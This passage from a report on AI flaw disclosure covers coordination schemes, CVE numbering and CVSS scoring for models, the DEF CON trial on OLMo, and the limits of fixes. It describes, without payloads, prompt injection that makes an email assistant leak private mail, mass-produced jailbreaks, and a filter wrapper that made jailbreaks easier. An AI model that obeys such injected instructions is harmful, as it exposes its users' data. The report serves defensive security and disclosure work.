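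The objection that developers may not respond is harder to answer, because no developer has to reply to a FLARE-AI report. Longpre and colleagues describe the system as a tool for coordination, and it does not prepare submissions for regulators. CERT/CC can put pressure on a company by publishing a note, but that does not guarantee a fix.

Standards currently place more requirements on people who find flaws than on developers. Transluce notes that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for independent evaluators, requires them to publish and follow a disclosure policy. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would have NIST develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database of flaws. The leaders of FLARE-AI, some of whose colleagues advised on the bill, expect this to encourage developers to fix problems. As Knight describes it, though, the bill places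 its duties on NIST rather than on developers. A public database would at least make it easier to see which companies leave reports unanswered.

FLARE-AI could also work better for some developers than for others. Its creators acknowledge that large organisations can more easily connect their systems to receive machine-readable reports, and that they mainly consulted North American and European groups. A small firm with one shared mailbox might receive the same file as an attachment that its staff don't know how to use.

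### Competition from software bugs found by AI

Reports of AI flaws also compete for attention with reports of bugs in ordinary software, which AI tools now find in large numbers. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) gives figures from three bug bounty platforms. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Submissions to Immunefi rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same period of 2025, and HackerOne's volume grew 22% in one quarter. Many of the reports are genuine, but invalid and duplicate ones have also increased.

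Growth on this scale can overwhelm a team that used to keep up. Suppose a team can review 100 reports a week and receives 80. If arrivals rise to 2.4 times that number, or 192, the backlog grows by 92 reports a week. After ten weeks, 920 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait more than nine weeks for review.

The US government's response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House (2026) announced in July. The executive order behind it, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, calls for a voluntary scheme to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, validate the findings, and prioritise repairs. One aim is to stop experts and their AI tools from all searching the same programs. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle.

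Gold Eagle deals with bugs that AI finds in any software, whereas FLARE-AI deals with flaws in AI systems, but both send cases through VINCE. Accounts differ on whether reports go to VINCE or Gold Eagle first. Steptoe describes reports going from VINCE to Gold Eagle for triage. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher that draws on CISA's later guidance, Gold Eagle validates AI-enabled reports and removes duplicates, then discloses the results through VINCE. People with traditional reports should keep using VINCE.

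If the second account is right, Gold Eagle could spare the analysts at VINCE much of the initial sorting. It could also send them many more valid cases, each with vendors to contact and a date to negotiate. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA says it will build new tools to support VINCE. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* reports that some security experts doubted the clearinghouse would work, and notes that little information was public.

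Measures that help with a flood of software bug reports could make AI flaws harder to report. HackerOne began using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and it now requires researchers to verify their identity before submitting reports. Identity checks probably discourage spam, but they also remove a reporting route for people who fear a lawsuit or a closed account. Automatic sorting is also harder for a hostile email that works six times in 50 than for a bug that crashes a program every time.

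Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can submit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how the Italian start-up Bynario found a serious flaw in macOS but could not report it because Apple had blocked further submissions from the firm. Apple has since contacted Bynario. A similar cap on a shared channel for AI flaws would particularly affect the few specialists who find most of the serious ones. A cap based on how many of a person's earlier reports were valid would do less damage, but it would be hard to apply to anonymous reporters.

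## Identifiers, severity scores and fixes for flaws in models

Once a report reaches the right people, the usual practice is to assign the flaw an identifier, rate its severity and fix it. For Heartbleed, each step concerned a few lines of code in known versions of OpenSSL. A flaw that a model has learned from data may not be located in specific lines of code, and the developer may be able to make it less frequent but not eliminate it.

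### A thought experiment about CVE numbers

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They considered assigning them to either learning algorithms or trained models.

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a model. One example is gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers, but the note had no CVE number.

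A trained model is the result of that procedure, usually a file that other developers can download. The example here was a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped two popular object detectors from detecting its wearer. The team called the imaginary entry "CVE-tee" and followed both cases through the six stages of handling a vulnerability.

| Stage | A number for gradient descent | A number for the trained detectors |
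|---|---|---|
| Discovery | One number would cover every product that uses the algorithm, because nobody knows a secure way to use it | Every released model would have at least one unresolved number |
| Report intake | Analysts would need new skills, and could not say what the worst realistic harm is | There would be far more entries, most of them probably rated critical |
| Analysis | Product makers rarely reveal which algorithm they use | A concrete example would help analysts find workarounds |
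| Coordination | The flaw is already public, and no vendor owns the algorithm | Nobody has a list of the products that contain the model |
| Disclosure | Researchers in this field usually publish without warning anyone | The same conflict with security practice would arise |
| Response | Defenders would get only general advice | Defenders could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras |

Ownership was the hardest problem for gradient descent. MD5, an old method of computing digital fingerprints, has a CVE number, and a standards body publishes its specification. Nobody maintains gradient descent in that way, so there is no one to notify of a flaw or to issue a new version.

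Spring and colleagues concluded that the CVE rules of the time favoured giving gradient descent a CVE number. But several of them, and some of CERT/CC's analysts, thought it belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of mistake. For example, reading past the end of a block of memory is a CWE type, and Heartbleed is one CVE-numbered case of it. Many organisations require their staff to promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE number. A number for gradient descent would have put those organisations in breach of their own policies, with no patch to install.

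That is a convincing reason to treat flaws in algorithms as weakness types. The case for assigning CVE numbers to flaws in trained models is stronger, since a model file can have a version, an owner and a download page. But Spring and colleagues warned that researchers might stop sharing their models if they saw a CVE number as a black mark. They expected the extra volume to be manageable, at no more than several hundred numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019.

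### What has received a number

In 2020 the CWE catalogue had one entry for attacks of this kind, CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly. MITRE has since added entries for generative AI. CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check a model's output properly, and CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside text without keeping it separate from instructions. A report on the email assistant could cite CWE-1427 even if nobody knew how to fix the flaw.

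Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. Individual records show how varied the numbered cases are:

- CVE-2018-10055 is an ordinary memory error in TensorFlow, a library for building models.
- CVE-2023-29374 concerns LangChain, a toolkit for building products on language models. A hostile prompt could make it run an attacker's code.
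- CVE-2025-32711 concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot. A hostile email could make the assistant disclose its user's data, much as in the email example used here.
- CVE-2019-8760 concerns Apple's Face ID. Apple said that it fixed the problem by improving the machine-learning models, so a number has at least once led to a change in a model.

Each record lists a product whose owner could make a change. This is also true of the record for the imitation attack on Proofpoint's email filter. According to Cattell and colleagues, the remedy was to limit the information the filter gave out, which made the model harder to copy.

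The CVE Program's current rules could cover more cases of this kind. Under these rules, numbering authorities should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it directly enables an attack or causes surprising security behaviour. An email assistant that sends mail without confirmation by default might qualify, even if its language model works as the model's developer expected. However, an authority may reject the case if the default is consistently well documented and widely known, so a clear warning in the manual could prevent the researcher from getting a CVE number.

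Authorities should also consider whether two weaknesses can be fixed independently. Suppose the same hostile message causes a leak in two companies' assistants, which share a model. If each company can stop the leak by adding a confirmation step, the two products probably need separate identifiers. If only a change to the shared model would help, one identifier might be enough.

A numbering authority must also offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict publication of the record. Otherwise, it loses its right to decide first, and the researcher can ask another authority. A developer that acts as a numbering authority therefore loses that right if researchers can reach it only by signing a non-disclosure agreement.

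These decisions require judgement, and the number of organisations making them has grown from about 120 in 2020 to 502 in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Board has discussed guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, as well as published case studies. Case studies would probably help more than another definition, because two authorities could compare a new prompt injection with an old one.

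Much of the CVE programme's recent work on AI concerns bugs that models find in software. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority to number the bugs their models find in certain software. This does not settle how to number flaws in the models themselves.

### What makes a report valid when outputs vary

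If a hostile message causes a leak in 12% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 28% chance of seeing no leak. A vulnerability report therefore needs to include the success rate and a record of every attempt.

Cattell and colleagues designed coordinated flaw disclosure, a process for such reports. It relies on the extended model card described earlier, in which the maker states what the model is for and what it cannot do.

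1. The reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have given, and an argument that these violate the card.
2. The maker checks whether the samples support the claim.
3. The maker decides whether the claim is within the card's scope and contradicts its stated intent. If the samples look biased or incomplete, the maker can reject the report or ask for more data.
4. The reporter can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel, which can examine the maker's confidential data.

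The process would also include software that stores the samples from accepted reports and automatically runs them on later versions of the model, because a flaw that one update removes can return with the next. Where outputs vary, the software would have to run each sample several times and compare how often the flaw appears, since a single run could miss it.

The panel matters because often only the maker has enough data to tell whether ten bad answers are unusual. Without a way to appeal, a maker could reject sound reports by saying its own figures look fine.

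The DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas hosted a public trial of part of this design in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model's documentation.

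The organisers deliberately wrote claims that no model could meet, including support for all common uses of a language model, so the number of reports does not indicate how many a normal product would receive. Each report took a lot of work to review, because the panel had to treat it as a small scientific paper.

Most reports failed the first check, most often because the reporter had shown one example of a known kind of failure without evidence that it happened systematically. The need for such evidence was unfamiliar to people used to ordinary bug bounties, where one working attack is usually enough.

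During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so at the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreak prompts. Both the original standard and the later change annoyed one security engineer, but he later won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small rewards, which is plausible but based on one person's experience.

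Two of the trial's discoveries would have been hard to make by testing the model alone. OLMo worked with a separate filter called WildGuard, and the panel had expected a guaranteed refusal whenever the filter detected a harmful request. Instead, the organisers' software sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and the panel noticed only while processing reports. A policy researcher also showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the panel then changed the model card to rule out that use.

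The logging system worked well. It recorded every prompt and answer, so reporters could not hide failed attempts. But the software gave participants no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues found the automated scores more confusing than useful. They think human labelling would be the most valuable feature to add.

Staff of the developer and its partner made the decisions, with volunteers speaking for the participants, so the trial did not test an independent panel. The published account is not independent either, since its writers include some of the developer's staff as well as Cattell and Ghosh, who designed the process. The trial is good evidence that strangers can learn to produce statistical reports with in-person help. It is much less certain that they would do so through a web form.

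McGregor and colleagues also recommend that an organisation consider prohibiting any use for which it cannot judge flaw reports. A developer with no medical experts, for example, would instruct its model to refuse medical questions. This is sensible if the model does refuse. If the developer changes only the documentation, it will have fewer reports to answer, but the model will behave as it did before.

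### How severe is a flaw?

Spring and colleagues tried to score the gradient-descent flaw under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An attacker might reach a model over a network, without a password or any help from the user, and might crash a car that depends on it. These assumptions give the maximum score of 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality. Under the scoring guide, scorers assume the reasonable worst case, which is nearly always a disaster because an algorithm can be part of almost anything. Spring and colleagues thought the problem probably lay with the scoring system.

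A finished product is easier to score. The table applies CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, to two versions of the email assistant that use the same language model and receive the same hostile message. The first can search the mailbox and send mail without confirmation. The second can only summarise the message on the screen.

| Question | Can search and send | Can only summarise |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Network | Network |
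| How complex is it? | Low | Low |
| Does it need special conditions? | None | None |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | None |
| What must the user do? | Passive (ask for a summary) | Passive (ask for a summary) |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (private mail leaks) | None |
| Loss of integrity | Low (mail goes out in the user's name) | Low (the summary is false) |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
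| Harm to other systems | None | None |
| **Score** | **7.1, High** | **5.3, Medium** |

The difference comes entirely from the permissions, so the language model's developer could not publish one score that was right for both products. Each product's maker has to calculate its own score and recalculate it whenever it adds a tool.

The scores also give little information about how often the attack works, because CVSS 4.0 has no field for a success rate. An assessor could answer "present" to the question about special conditions, because that answer covers attacks that may need several tries. The first score would then fall to about 6, which is Medium, so two careful assessors could put the same leak in different categories. A message that works once in 50 attempts could also receive the same score as one that works 25 times in 50. Publishing the success rate next to the score would solve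 most of this problem.

OWASP has proposed a scoring system for AI agents that starts from a CVSS score and also considers properties such as autonomy, tool use and unpredictable behaviour. These properties are relevant to the email assistant, but its ability to send mail has already raised its confidentiality score, so an assessor who adds points for tool use may count the same danger twice.

Developers can also use their own severity scales. The OLMo panel in effect did so when it paid ten times as much for a systematic failure as for a single prompt. Scoring flaws by breadth helps a developer decide what to retrain, but it would be a poor guide for the email assistant, where one message that empties a mailbox matters more than a hundred that produce rude summaries.

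Spring and colleagues preferred a system in which each organisation sets priorities according to its own situation. This suits flaws whose effects depend on the product, but outsiders lose the single public score that lets them compare flaws. Even for ordinary software, that score is only a starting point for setting priorities. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, one speaker pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

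### What counts as a fix

Security teams distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the product, from a mitigation, which makes an attack harder or less harmful. Most remedies for flaws in models are mitigations, including many that look like fixes.

Retraining can reduce a flaw, but it can be expensive and make the model less accurate. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes the winning entry in a competition to make an image classifier resist subtle changes to images. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, its training used over a billion additional images, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. The paper also reports that OpenAI found a bug in GPT-3, its main language model at the time, and decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

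A patch that defends against one attack may make another easier. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a military classifier that becomes better at spotting hidden tanks and, as a result, easier to trick into seeing tanks that are not there. The owner might reasonably decide not to install such a patch.

Suppose retraining the email assistant lowers the success rate of hostile messages from 12% to 1%. An attacker who sends 50 of them still has about a 40% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A filter that blocks known hostile phrases might produce the same improvement in a test but do worse once attackers reword their messages. Both test results depend on the attacks the tester used.

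If a narrower permission prevents the assistant from sending anything until the user approves the recipient and the text, the model still obeys hostile instructions, but a leak now also requires the user to make a mistake. Removing the assistant's ability to send would close this route completely, but customers would lose a feature they may have paid for.

An advisory that describes a flaw only as "fixed" hides these differences. If the fix is a retrained model or a filter, the advisory should give the attack success rate before and after, the attacks used to measure it, and whether those attacks were new. If the fix is a permission change, the advisory should state which action the product now blocks and which settings would allow it again.

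The OLMo panel's fix for the legal advice was to rule out that use in the model card, which did not change the model's answers. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users, but that can be true only of users who read the card.

**Copies of an open model are even harder to fix.** A company that runs its model online can replace it for everyone overnight. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change or recall their copies. The detectors in the CVE-tee example had many versions, written by different people for different software, and one had been available since 2016. Spring and colleagues thought that even tracking them all would be difficult.

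Many users also train their copy further for their own purposes, as medical developers have done with Meta's Llama models. If they switched to the corrected original, they would lose that training and have to repeat it on the new version, then test the result. A small firm may decide that this is not worth the expense. The flaw may also matter less in the new product. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that confusing red with green is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.

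### Telling users, and showing them the attack

If the maker cannot remove a flaw, somebody else has to decide whether to accept it. Lohn and Hoffman therefore argue that disclosure should inform users and their security teams as well as vendors. They compare many AI systems to old software that the maker no longer supports. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because it still relied on old Windows XP machines.

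They criticise the argument that disclosing a weakness in an already insecure product gains nothing. The British government has used this argument to justify withholding vulnerabilities in unsupported software and in software it calls vulnerable by design. Applied to AI, the argument could keep people from learning about the risks of a large share of the products they use.

Users can act on such a warning only if the product gives them a choice. A company could stop its email assistant from sending messages, block its access to confidential mailboxes, or buy another product. Someone with a free account may have no settings to change, so the warning would help them much less.

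Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to include working demonstrations, for two reasons. Security teams can often find vulnerable ordinary software by scanning for version numbers, but this does not work well for models that differ from one customer to the next, so teams have to try the attack. Lohn and Hoffman also considered publication less risky than for ordinary software because attacks on AI were unreliable in practice. For instance, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a classifier fails if the classifier recognises the launcher in a single frame.

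The first reason still applies, particularly to models that customers have trained further. The strength of the second depends on the attack. The road tests by Wang and colleagues support it for stickers, most of which never worked on a real car. It is much weaker for prompt injection, because anyone can copy a hostile message and send it to thousands of people, and an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Lohn and Hoffman wrote in March 2022, before assistants with access to people's mail were common.

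Publishing a demonstration is more dangerous when there is no fix, because attackers can use it for as long as the flaw remains. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict and call the timing and extent of disclosure an open question. For the email assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to tell all users immediately what the assistant might do and which permission to remove. Security teams that need to check their own installation could then receive a test message designed to make the assistant send an invented secret to a dead address. A skilled reader would still learn how the attack works from this message, so the sender should check who is asking for it.

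Researchers also need to tell makers about attacks on their AI systems before publishing. Spring and colleagues noted that academics usually don't, partly because they are under pressure to publish quickly. The need to inform users doesn't justify skipping this step, since a maker with a week's notice might at least add a confirmation screen.

### Where existing records fall short

Users, researchers and makers would benefit from a record of real attacks. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases and collections as they stood in June 2025. The largest, from the OECD, had more than 4,500 entries, while MITRE's collection of case studies had 31. Five of the nine relied mainly on press reports and research papers, and three accepted direct submissions. Only one collected anonymous reports, and only one concentrated on AI security. By their count, three contained incidents that others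 could reproduce.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that neither incident databases nor the CVE system can simply expand to cover AI security. Incident databases record who suffered harm, but usually leave out how the attacker caused it. CVE records describe a weakness in a product, but almost every model has the same general weaknesses, so another record that a classifier is open to evasion adds little. They would rather collect evidence of which attacks people use, because testers cannot try every possible input and need to know where to start.

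Evidence of a flaw in a model is difficult to share. The people affected may be unable to publish the model or the data because these are trade secrets, and without them nobody else can repeat the attack. One solution is to identify the mechanism and demonstrate it on a public model. In one known case, a particular string made a language model repeat sensitive text from its training data, and other developers could test their own models for the same behaviour. But the cause is often unclear, because bad training data, a reused model or a mistake in the code may produce the same symptom.

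Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them together as "disclosure datasets", because there may be no fix to wait for. Developers would then prepare for many attacks at once and would have time to restrict access before the release. This could work well for jailbreaks, which are numerous and similar, but it would work badly for the email leak, because private mail would stay exposed during the wait for the next batch.

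They also recommend precise version numbers that ordinary users can see, and a list of the models and data inside each product, like the component lists some software makers already publish. These lists would help with several problems Spring and colleagues found in 2020. A coordinator could look up which assistants contain an affected model and contact their makers, and a hospital could check whether its own product contains that model.

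Bieringer and colleagues go too far when they call the attempt to apply existing methods "doomed to fail". The records for LangChain and Microsoft 365 Copilot show that the CVE system can handle a language-model flaw when a named product runs hostile code or leaks data. Their criticism is much stronger for a weakness in a model copied into thousands of other products, because the owners of the others learn nothing from a CVE number for one product.
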